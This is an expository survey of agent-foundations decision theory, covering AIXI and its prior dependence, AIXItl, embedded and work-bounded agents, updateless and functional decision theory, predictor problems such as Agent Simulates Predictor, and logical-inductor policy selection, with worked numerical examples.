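Program lengths depend on the programming language, so AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that this choice can make the largest possible difference to a policy's score, although Hutter had expected it to matter only slightly. They score a policy by its expected reward under a universal mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any AIXI policy and any ε above 0, there is another universal mixture under which that policy scores at most ε, while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε.

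Suppose an environment gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose under the original mixture, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. A new mixture that gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the original mixture a weight of 0.01 is still universal, because every environment in the class keeps a positive weight. Under the new mixture, AIXI's old policy scores at most ε = 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

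They also show that every computable policy comes within ε of the maximum under some universal mixture, so even a policy of doing nothing can be almost optimal. Excluding such mixtures as contrived makes the case for AIXI depend on a judgement about which languages are natural. Optimizing over all functions still requires choosing a language, because the language determines the weights of the environments.

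### AIXItl

To get an agent that a computer could run in principle, Hutter limits the policies to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. He first considers limiting the environments instead and searching by brute force through every sequence of actions. The resulting agent would match any brute-force chess program that runs in time t, using about 2^l times as much computation. But such a program plays very badly under a reasonable time limit, so matching one is not much of an achievement.

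AIXItl runs all the allowed policies and uses the best one. The problem is to tell which is best, because a policy's expected reward under the universal mixture is uncomputable. Hutter therefore requires each program to output a rating along with its action. The rating estimates the program's own expected future reward from that point on. A bad program could output an enormous rating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a formal proof that their ratings never exceed their true expected reward after any history. It works as follows:

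1. Check every string of l_P bits to see whether it is a proof of this kind for some program, and keep the programs with proofs.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

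The optimality theorem covers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most l_P bits that its ratings are never too high. After every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as any such program's. Each cycle, AIXItl runs on the order of 2^l programs for t steps each, which takes time of order t × 2^l. With l = 100, which is tiny for a useful program, AIXItl needs about 10^30 times as long as one of the programs it runs. Checking the proofs beforehand takes time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P), and l_P is usually much larger than l.

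The theorem compares programs by their ratings, which may be far below their true values. Suppose program A has a rating of 5 and a true value of 5, while program B has a true value of 9 but can justify a rating of only 1. AIXItl follows A because its rating is higher. Hutter acknowledges that some good programs may take too long to justify their ratings, and that for others a short proof, or any proof, may not exist. He also notes that AIXItl can switch programs from one cycle to the next, which may be a problem because a program may find it hard to continue what another started, as when a chess player takes over someone else's game halfway through.

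AIXItl does not solve Russell and Subramanian's problem of finding the best program for a given machine. Its program is very short, of length order log(l × t × l_P), but it runs for far more than t steps, so it is outside the class of programs it searches. Asymptotic bounded optimality also allows a faster machine, but the speedup must stay constant as problems get harder, whereas the speedup AIXItl needs doubles with each bit added to the length limit.

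### Agents inside their environments

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines that cannot read each other's working memory, so the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring removed this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where the environment computes the agent. A designer chooses a starting program of limited length, and the environment determines how that program runs and whether it changes. This makes the problem code-dependent, so the designer has to optimize over programs.

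Wyeth and Hutter study another way of including the agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AIXI's environment programs take actions as inputs and don't predict them. In a variant called Joint AIXI, a single universal mixture covers the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations with their rewards), and the agent predicts by conditioning:

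P(percept | history, action) = M(history, action, percept) / M(history, action).

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable, although M is. Joint AIXI fails to learn some adversarially chosen sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter present it to illustrate such failures rather than as a good design. The mismatch between AIXI's two spaces may be part of the problem. If an agent's policy is uncomputable, there may be no program that generates the joint sequence of actions and percepts, even when the percepts follow a simple rule.

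Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), predicts its own future actions. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how each policy's weight changes according to how well the policy predicts the agent's actions. For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as predicted. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without having to search for the best action at every later step.

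This can go wrong if the agent underestimates how well it will choose later. Suppose that turning right gives a reward of 6, while turning left leads to a second choice between 10 and 0. AIXI turns left because it plans to take the 10. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50% chance of taking the 10, it values turning left at 5 and turns right. It may turn right every time, and so never learn that it would have taken the 10.

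The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal assumes that the agent's own policy belongs to the class of policies in its mixture. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that Catt and colleagues did not construct a class that meets this condition. They construct one using a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests that Self-AIXI should occasionally take a random action, and proves that its behaviour then comes within a small margin of optimal in the long run, without the unjustified assumptions.

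### Work-bounded agents

AIXI treats an environment as simple if a short program can simulate it, even if that program takes an astronomically long time to run. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with a public key. A short program can decrypt the message by trying every possible factor of the key, so AIXI needs very little information to learn to read it, whereas a real agent would run out of time.

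*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a framework that counts this work. A work-bounded agent is a fixed system with a changing internal state, which can hold programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished computations. Its work includes reading observations, updating its beliefs and deciding what to compute and what to keep. To compare such agents, the framework holds fixed the goal, the storage capacity, the rules for counting work and the boundary of the system. Sunehag measures the difficulty of a task by its work-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest extra input that lets the system reach a given standard within a given amount of work.

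One of Sunehag's examples is a search for a secret string of n bits. The system tests candidates in order, and the secret is the last one. With n = 20 and no help, it needs 2^20 tests, or about a million. Each correct bit supplied in advance halves the number of tests. If the system can run only 1,000 tests, it needs 11 bits of help, which leave 512 candidates. The work-bounded complexity is therefore 11 bits, and it would be 0 with a limit of 1.5 million tests. A short program that tries every candidate exists in either case, so ordinary description length doesn't reflect this difference.

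A better program can have the same effect as a hint. In another example, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differed from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it didn't. Directly simulating one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 cell updates. But when the number of steps, n, is a power of two, the result depends only on the original values of that cell and the cell n places to its right. A program that uses this shortcut only has to move along the row and compare two bits. Both programs compute the same function, but an agent with a small computation budget can use only the shortcut.

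Finding the shortcut also takes work, which Sunehag counts separately. One method tests every possible routine up to a certain length on a set of training tasks, alternating each with an exhaustive search so that the test always ends, and then keeps the routine with the lowest total work. Like AIXItl, this method examines exponentially many programs, but it does so once instead of in every cycle, and later tasks can reuse the result. The chosen routine needs no more total work on the training tasks than exhaustive search alone. This guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks, where the routine may save nothing.

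## Choosing a whole mapping from observations to actions

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 for policy-dependent problems such as Newcomb's. In the first version, now called UDT1, the agent picks the best output for the input it has received. Dai then found a case where picking outputs separately for each input fails to coordinate them, and replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1, in which the agent picks a whole function from inputs to outputs and then applies it to its input.

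### Ignoring what you have seen

In the problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $100, but only if it forecasts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, you gain nothing by paying. But a policy of paying earns an average of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

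Causal decision theory recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them. Both start from what you now know, including that the coin landed tails. Both can recommend paying if you think you might be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. UDT1 does not update on the observation. It ranks each action a by the prior expected utility of a program that returns a when it receives this input, so it recommends paying. The overview *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

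The overview applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. She loses 10 from a theft and another 50 if she hunts him down, so once Bob has stolen, she does better to let it go. But if Bob always steals from people who let it go and steals only 1% of the time from people who don't, Alice loses an average of 10 if her policy is to let it go and 0.6 if her policy is to hunt him down. Game theorists usually exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out once the other player has acted. UDT allows them if they leave the player better off on average, which critics may find hard to accept in the 1% of cases where Bob steals anyway and Alice has to lose another 50.

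### Two copies that must differ

Dai's counterexample to UDT1 involves two copies of the same program. One receives the input 1 and the other receives 2, and each must output A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about the total. There are four mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
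| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

A copy running UDT1 that receives input 1 values output A at $20 times the probability that the other copy outputs B, and output B at $20 times the probability that the other copy outputs A. Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so the two values are equal. The second copy runs the same program, so it reaches the same tie and breaks it in the same way. If the rule is to choose the letter that comes first in the alphabet, both copies output A and earn nothing.

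Under UDT1.1, each copy sets its input aside and evaluates the four mappings. There is again a tie, this time between the second and third rows, but it causes no problem because both copies choose the earlier row. Each copy then looks up its input in that mapping, and one outputs A while the other outputs B.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. The agent cares about a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, which represent the world. E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each program, and U(E) is its utility. The agent also has a "mathematical intuition" M, which assigns probabilities to these sequences. In UDT1, M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns output Y on input X. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y that maximizes

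EU_X(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

UDT1.1 adds a set I of mappings that the algorithm might be implementing, and M(f, E) is now the probability of E if the algorithm implements the mapping f. The agent finds the f in I that maximizes

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E),

calls it f*, and returns f*(X). The maximization doesn't involve X, so the agent only has to do it once. Although the agent and its world are programs, it chooses among functions, and M doesn't distinguish between two programs that compute the same one.

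Neither version specifies where M comes from, so one can defend UDT1 by giving the first copy an M that assigns probability 1 to the other outputting B, and the second copy an M that assigns probability 1 to the other outputting A. UDT1 then earns the $20. But with a suitable M, UDT1 can be made to choose any output in any problem, including the worst, so this defence relies on M to solve the problem. A better defence is to require that M make its predictions with probability 1, and that they be correct both about what happens and about what would happen if one copy's output changed and the other's didn't. In this game, UDT1 earns $20 with any M that meets those conditions, though the agent still needs some way to settle on one of the two winning mappings.

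### Local and global optima

Those conditions amount to requiring a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The players here are the same agent in different situations, and they all have the same payoff. The best mapping is always an equilibrium, since otherwise changing one entry would improve it, but other equilibria can be worse.

*Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Choosing $20 both times is best, but choosing $10 both times is also an equilibrium, because changing only one choice reduces the payment to nothing. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats the simulated choice as independent of its own and assigns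 probability s to that choice being $20. Choosing $10 then has an expected value of 10(1 − s) and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20s, so the agent chooses $10 whenever s is below one third. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings, so it always chooses $20.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a more general result for agents that act only on their current observation. It calls a policy locally optimal if the policy is consistent with causal decision theory when the agent uses the self-indication assumption (SIA) to work out where it might be. SIA gives more weight to possibilities in which the agent makes its current observation more often. Every globally optimal policy is locally optimal, but the converse is false.

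A driver who passes two identical exits, and can't remember at either whether he has already passed one, shows the gap. Leaving at the first exit pays 1, leaving at the second pays 0 and driving past both pays 2. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is

(1 − c) × 1 + c(1 − c) × 0 + c² × 2 = 1 − c + 2c².

Always continuing pays 2. But a driver who always leaves knows that he must be at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1, so leaving is locally optimal. Continuing slightly more often doesn't help either, since c = 0.1 gives 0.92. (UDT1 gets this case right because both exits provide the same input, so one output settles both turns.)

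### Functional decision theory as a search over programs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that other parts of the world, such as a twin or a predictor, may also compute. The theory's basic formula selects an action, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a policy, for the same reason that Dai moved to UDT1.1.

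The program-search reading of the theory, which earlier handled Newcomb's problem with a program called Env, reduces it to one line:

Policy* = argmax over policies of Env(Policy).

In the prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, Env runs the policy once for each player. It returns 10 if both cooperate, −5 if both defect, 20 if only the agent defects and −20 if only the twin does. Env therefore returns 10 for the policy "cooperate" and −5 for "defect", so the search picks cooperation. A causal decision theorist holds the twin's move fixed and defects, because defecting yields 20 instead of 10 if the twin cooperates and −5 instead of −20 if the twin defects.

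As with Newcomb's problem, a search over functions would find the same policy, because Env calls the policy only for its output. That search is UDT1.1 with an M that is certain of the outcome. The formulation makes it easier to see which parts of the world depend on the policy because it writes the environment as a program.

Allowing arbitrary programs as policies causes two problems. First, a program that can remember how often Env has called it can take one box on the first call, when the predictor is making the forecast, and both boxes on the second. It then gets $1,001,000, and the forecast doesn't match its actual choice. To exclude this, the program must be required to behave as a function, always giving the same output for the same input. Second, a search that tries programs one after another gets stuck on the first that never halts. The examples avoid the second problem by offering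 only two policies, both of which halt.

A search over programs would have an advantage if Env depended on the policy's text or running time. It may have to in the problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, where a weak predictor reasons about the code of a stronger agent. A separate difficulty is that programs that simulate each other may never finish.

### 2^1023 policies

The move from outputs to mappings makes the search far larger. Suppose an agent acts and then receives an observation, n times over, with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations at each step. A policy needs one entry for each history of fewer than n observations. There are roughly |O|^n of these histories, so there are roughly |A|^(|O|^n) policies. With two actions, two observations and n = 10, the exact number of histories is

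1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023,

and the number of policies is 2^1023, or about 9 × 10^307. An eleventh step squares that number and then doubles it.

One can solve an action-dependent problem of the same size by starting with the last action and working backwards, choosing the best action after each possible sequence of earlier actions and observations. This takes 349,525 comparisons between two actions, which a laptop can do in well under a second. It works because the best action in one situation doesn't depend on what the agent would do in a situation it has already ruled out. That independence doesn't hold if a predictor can respond to the whole policy.

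No general shortcut can replace exhaustive search. For any policy π, there is an environment that gives a utility of 1 if the agent's policy is exactly π and 0 if any of the 1,023 entries differs. Trying a wrong policy reveals only that it is wrong, so a search by trial may have to test nearly every policy. Someone with a description of the environment could read π from it, but only because the description contains the answer. Learning theorists have similar no-free-lunch results for learners that assume nothing about what they are learning.

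Describing the environment is a problem in itself. Specifying an arbitrary policy-dependent environment requires the probability of each next observation for every combination of history and policy, or about 10^311 numbers in the binary example. UDT1.1 is "updateless", but its prior must contain all this information before it starts.

### Locally affine environments

To make progress, one has to restrict the environments. One option is to assume that they are locally affine. This means that the probability of each observation after a given history is a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities in all its possible situations. With two actions and two observations, the probability that the next observation after a history h is 1 has the form

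c + sum over h′ of m(h′) × π(h′),

where π(h′) is the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history h′. The weight m(h′) measures the influence of the agent's behaviour at h′ on what happens at h. If m(h′) is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 at h′ raises the probability by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

One then only has to specify how each situation affects each of the others, which takes about |A| × |O|^(2n+1) numbers. In the binary example, this reduces the count from 10^311 to 2^22, or about 4.2 million.

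The assumption also limits how much an agent's early plans can constrain its later actions. An updateless agent may give some weight to an environment that rewards exact obedience to one plan and punishes any departure. Evidence can't rule out such an environment, because the agent may always suspect that it is in a hypothetical case that a predictor is using to decide what happens in the real one. In a locally affine environment, however, the total influence on any one observation is limited. The formula above must give a value between 0 and 1 for every policy. Its value is highest when the agent takes action 1 wherever m is positive and action 0 wherever m is negative, and lowest when the agent does the reverse. The difference between these values is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so that sum is at most 1. If 1,000 situations have equal influence, each can change the probability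 by at most 0.001.

Many policy-dependent environments don't have this form. One can still approximate a smooth environment near a default policy, as a tangent approximates a curve. But the approximate "probabilities" may fall below 0 or above 1, and the limit on influence no longer holds.

Even in a locally affine environment, the best action in one situation can depend on the rest of the policy. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent chooses to fight. Each probability is affine in p, but the expected utility multiplies two of them together:

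0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The best policy is to fight one time in four, which gives an expected utility of 0.5625. In larger problems, expected utility can be a complicated polynomial in thousands of action probabilities, and maximizing it may again be impractical.

Improving the policy in small steps takes less computation. The slope of the expected utility here is 0.5 − 2p, so fighting slightly more often helps when p is below one quarter and hurts when p is above it. The agent can do this without randomizing, by fighting whenever it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time and playing safe otherwise. If its expectations are accurate in the long run, it will end up fighting about a quarter of the time. In the coin game, though, an agent that expects to ask for $10 would never leave the worse equilibrium this way.

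### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

An agent that learns by trial and error may not reach even a local optimum of this kind. Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the reward that follows each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. They proved that in their policy-dependent models, which they call Newcomblike decision processes, such an agent can't converge to a policy unless the policy is ratifiable, meaning that it chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy.

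In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the learner's current policy. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

With the monster, fighting yields an average reward of 0.75 at the optimum of p = ¼, while playing safe yields 0.5, so the learner starts to fight more often. The two rewards are equal only at p = ½, where the average is 0.5, the same as never fighting. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't stay at ½ either. It swings between mostly fighting and mostly playing safe.

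The slope of the expected utility explains the difference between the two methods. It can be written as

(1 − p) − 0.5 − p.

The first two terms are the difference between the rewards for fighting and playing safe, which the learner sees. The last term is the reward lost by making the monster more likely to be prepared. The learner ignores this loss because it compares actions under its current policy. A learner that kept each policy fixed long enough to measure its average reward would find the best one in both examples. But it would be searching over functions, and with 2^1023 of them it could try only a tiny fraction.

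### Information that the table leaves out

A lookup table specifies how the agent responds to observations from its environment. To choose a good table, someone has to calculate expected utilities, forecast the agent's behaviour and estimate how its choices affect predictors. The results of these calculations are also information, and they affect which table is chosen, but the table has no rows for them. An observation is plannable if the agent can write a response to it in advance, and unplanned otherwise.

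An agent might have to bet on whether the number of primes below a million is even or odd. A table written before anyone has done the calculation can only contain a guess. An agent that counts the primes first always wins by betting on even, since there are 78,498. The designer could count them before writing the table, but the designer would then be the one responding to an unplanned observation.

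In general, choosing after learning a fact x is at least as good as choosing before, provided that nothing else reacts to when or how the choice is made:

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)].

If x is plannable, a table can achieve the right-hand side by listing the best y for each x. If x is the result of a calculation, one could add a row for each possible result, but the table would be much larger, and choosing a good one would require further calculations whose results have no rows. The agent could run a program that estimates mathematical probabilities for a fixed time and then commit to a table, but the table would have no plan for anything the agent learned later. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that a complete version of UDT would need a sound theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. These facts include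 the agent's own future actions.

Under UDT1.01, a 2024 proposal, the agent does not plan everything in advance. It responds to each plannable history by running an algorithm on whatever unplanned information it has by then. To evaluate an action, UDT1.01 adds up the action's effects on the future, on the agent's past (where something may have predicted the action) and on branches of events that didn't happen. It uses the agent's current beliefs to judge effects on the future. For effects on the past and on other branches, it defers to the most recent earlier version of the agent that could still have committed to the action and had not yet seen the result. It uses the most recent such version because earlier ones know less, while any later version would treat the result as settled.

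Another correction accounts for early commitments, which may have an effect that later choices lack. For example, an opponent may be able to see a promise made today but not be clever enough to predict what the agent will do tomorrow. None of these considerations is absolute, so an agent can break an old commitment if the ordinary consequences matter much more than it expected when it made the commitment.

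The optimality claim for UDT1.01 concerns small changes to any rule that assigns algorithms, possibly at random, to plannable histories. Under the theorem's assumptions, shifting a small amount of probability to UDT1.01 at any one history does at least as well as shifting the same amount to any other algorithm. This claim covers more alternatives than UDT1.1 considers, because the other algorithms may also use unplanned information. But it is weaker in another way, since UDT1.1 finds the best mapping overall and improving one history at a time may not.

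The proposal has large gaps, which its author acknowledges. The proof needs assumptions about the agent's beliefs that he calls "concerningly strong". The natural source of such beliefs is a logical inductor, an algorithm that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements, but connecting one directly to UDT1.01 doesn't work. The amount of information also still grows exponentially with the number of steps, n. Tracking only how each future situation affects present expected utility takes on the order of |A| × |O|^n numbers, which is 2,048 for ten steps in the binary example and about two million for twenty. Grouping similar situations could reduce this much further, if someone found a principled way to decide which situations are similar.

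## When payoffs depend on how the answer is computed

A weak predictor may be unable to follow a stronger agent's reasoning to the end. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program for a million steps. If the program finishes, the predictor knows the choice and fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. If it doesn't finish, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. This is the limited predictor problem, and it treats four simple programs as follows:

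| Program | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box at once | full | $1,000,000 |
| Count to two million, then take one box | empty | $0 |
| Take both boxes at once | empty | $1,000 |
| Count to two million, then take both boxes | empty | $1,000 |

The two one-box programs compute the same function, but the fast one gets a million dollars and the slow one gets nothing, so the problem is code-dependent. The slow program is easy to fix here, because its counting doesn't affect its answer. In a related problem, the agent loses the million because it can calculate what the predictor did.

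### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev published it the next year, in *Example decision theory problem*, as a case where agents with a lot of computing power sometimes do worse than agents with little. The predictor lacks the computing power to simulate the agent, so it reasons about the agent's code. It fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will take that box alone. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

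*What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent that searches for proofs of theorems of the form "if this program outputs A, the utility is U", and outputs the A with the highest U. The program has only one output, so most of these theorems have false premises. The theorem the agent acts on has a true premise, because acting on it makes the premise true. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's program, the agent can prove that taking one box pays more, so it takes one.

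Against the weak predictor, things go differently:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. That fact now has probability 1 for the agent, whichever action it considers.
3. If the box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of $0. The agent takes both in either case.
4. The predictor can't carry out step 1, but it can prove that step 3 has the same result either way. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque one empty.
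5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box. The agent takes both and gets $1,000.

A program whose only instruction is "take one box" has the same two possible outputs as the agent that simulates the predictor. The predictor can prove in one line what this program will do, so the program gets $1,000,000. The simulating agent gets $999,000 less, even though the forecast and the simulation are both correct and it takes the better action given an empty box. This happens because the agent no longer treats the forecast as depending on its choice.

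### Stronger axioms

An agent and its predictor can also differ in what they can prove. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC is a standard set for mathematics as a whole. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true, but PA can't prove that ZFC is sound.

Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor in PA. The predictor searches for a PA proof, of any length, that the agent takes one box, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large fixed length. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves it, then it is true because PA is sound. If the agent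 does take one box, PA can prove this by writing out every step of the agent's search, which is finite. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Unless ZFC is inconsistent, it can't prove that taking both yields $1,001,000, because acting on that proof would leave the box empty and make the theorem false. The agent therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

If the two proof searches are swapped, the agent searches all PA proofs and the predictor searches ZFC proofs of limited length. The predictor's search is now finite, so PA can prove its result. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and proves no higher payoff for either action. The agent therefore takes both in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

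The swap exchanges computing power as well as axioms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. But it does show that forecasting by mathematical proof doesn't in itself make the agent do badly. With ZFC, the agent could prove that the predictor's theorems were true, and so could treat the forecast as a consequence of its own choice. With PA, it had to work out the forecast by simulation. Taking both boxes is arguably correct in that case, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A comment on *Example decision theory problem* makes the related complaint that Slepnev's version gives the predictor an advantage the agent can't share, because both systems would be inconsistent if each had an axiom asserting the other's consistency.

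### Is the problem fair?

Any decision theory loses if somebody is determined to punish it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of a rule that always picks the alphabetically first action, which beats every sensible theory if a predictor pays only agents that follow it. The paper therefore compares theories on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. It counts Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why the agent takes one box, as long as it does so predictably. The Alignment Forum's *Fair problem class* has a similar definition, under which payoffs may depend on choices and policies but not directly on the algorithm.

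The limited predictor problem fails this test, since two programs for the same function get different payoffs. Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to classify. The agent that takes both boxes gets what anyone who took both would get, and the predictor doesn't penalize its method. We see that the payoff depends on code only when we add a program that takes one box for reasons too complicated for the predictor to prove, and gets $0. The word "predictably" in Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of Newcomb's problem covers this difference, but a lookup table of an agent's outputs doesn't record how predictable the agent is.

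Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their notion of fairness isn't yet precise. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts the same way as the copy. Payoffs depend only on actions, yet Fiona always loses, while other agents may win. It seems fairer to compare her score with a rival's in a game that uses a copy of the rival instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to convert one game into the other.

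Slepnev has named three classes of fair problem for UDT, which he regards as basically equivalent:

- games with one player, chance events and imperfect information
- programs that can consult a halting oracle
- formulas in provability logic, a logic of statements about what is provable

*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2014) represents a decision problem as a tree that branches at chance events and at the player's choices. Choices that the player can't tell apart are grouped, and the solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility. Two copies of an agent become one player who moves twice, and in counterfactual mugging, the predictor's simulation of the player becomes another of the player's moves. But the tree can't represent a fact that the player could work out by thinking longer, so Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit.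 Slepnev agrees that this problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, but he has not found any fair class that consists of ordinary programs.

A commenter on his 2011 post went further and called the problem ill-posed. In this commenter's scheme, a world turns a strategy into an outcome, and a decision theory turns a world and a set of preferences into a strategy. The predictor is part of the world, so it is allowed to simulate the strategy but not the theory that chose it. The scheme clearly describes what it means to optimize over functions, but it assumes too much as an argument against the problem, because people do predict each other from how they think, and nothing prevents a computer from doing the same.

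Dai doubts that a class of fair problems is much use if it excludes this problem. He thinks a decision theory might handle it well without doing worse elsewhere, and he would judge theories by the trade-offs they offer across the problems that people and AI systems can be expected to face. He devised a bargaining game that seems to be a precursor of Drescher's problem, and being clever is commonly a disadvantage in bargaining. In some games, the other players have a reason to remove anyone who exceeds a certain level of rationality. I don't see an answer to this objection in the fairness criterion, because it was never meant to describe which problems are common.

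Another way to defend the problem as fair is to repeat it. If the agent and the predictor face a long series of instances, and both know what happened in the earlier ones, a predictor that learns from experience will eventually recognize an agent that always takes one box, whatever its source code looks like. In the long run only the policy matters, so the problem is fair. Abram Demski has argued more generally that agents who learn to reason about each other are in effect playing a repeated game, even if they meet only once. The first round is still a difficulty, because an agent much stronger than its predictor can work out the forecast and do the opposite. It isn't obvious why anyone should expect the predictor to be right before it has any experience, or how the agent would know that it was.

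### Logical inductors

Demski's own remedy uses a logical inductor, which finds probabilities for mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market on them. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs with limited running time, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, a statement might say that a certain digit of π, too remote to calculate yet, is a 7. If shares in such statements regularly cost much less than 10 cents, a trader could profit by buying them all, because about one in ten would pay $1. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents over a long series. Once there has been time to calculate the digit, the price moves to nearly $0 or $1. These guarantees apply in the long run and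 place almost no limits on prices after a short one.

### Choosing early and acting late

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski's agent runs the inductor twice. It uses rough probabilities from a short run to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices from a much longer run as input and outputs an action. Most useful policies are simple, such as "take the action with the highest expected utility at the later prices", and rely on the inductor for the difficult computation. The list of candidate policies grows over time, but it has to grow slowly, because otherwise the policy with the highest estimate would tend to be one that the inductor had overestimated.

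Suppose the agent can run for a million steps and the predictor for 10,000, and the agent chooses its policy after 100 steps. The agent can still calculate the forecast exactly, but only after it has chosen a policy for using it. Because it doesn't know the forecast at step 100, it can still see that a one-box policy is correlated with a full box. The predictor has time to repeat those 100 steps, find out which policy the agent chose, and respond to it.

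If the predictor puts money in the opaque box in proportion to its probability that the agent takes one box, as in the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues studied, the agent does best by always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in the full $1,000,000 whenever that probability is at least 95%, the agent can average almost $1,000,050 by taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

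The same method handles counterfactual mugging when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as whether a remote digit of π is even. An agent that chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit agrees to pay. Demski also considers a robot whose creator reads its code and switches it on only if it will predictably plant flowers. The robot dislikes planting flowers but would rather do so than never exist. It plants them if it chooses its policy before it can deduce that it exists, which is impossible if its axioms already include that fact.

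All this depends on when the short run stops. If it stops late, the agent already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. If it stops early, the agent commits itself based on prices that may be nonsense. Demski, who calls the method "a dirty trick", treats this as a real trade-off: to pay up when the coin is easier to calculate, an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He offers no principle for choosing when to stop.

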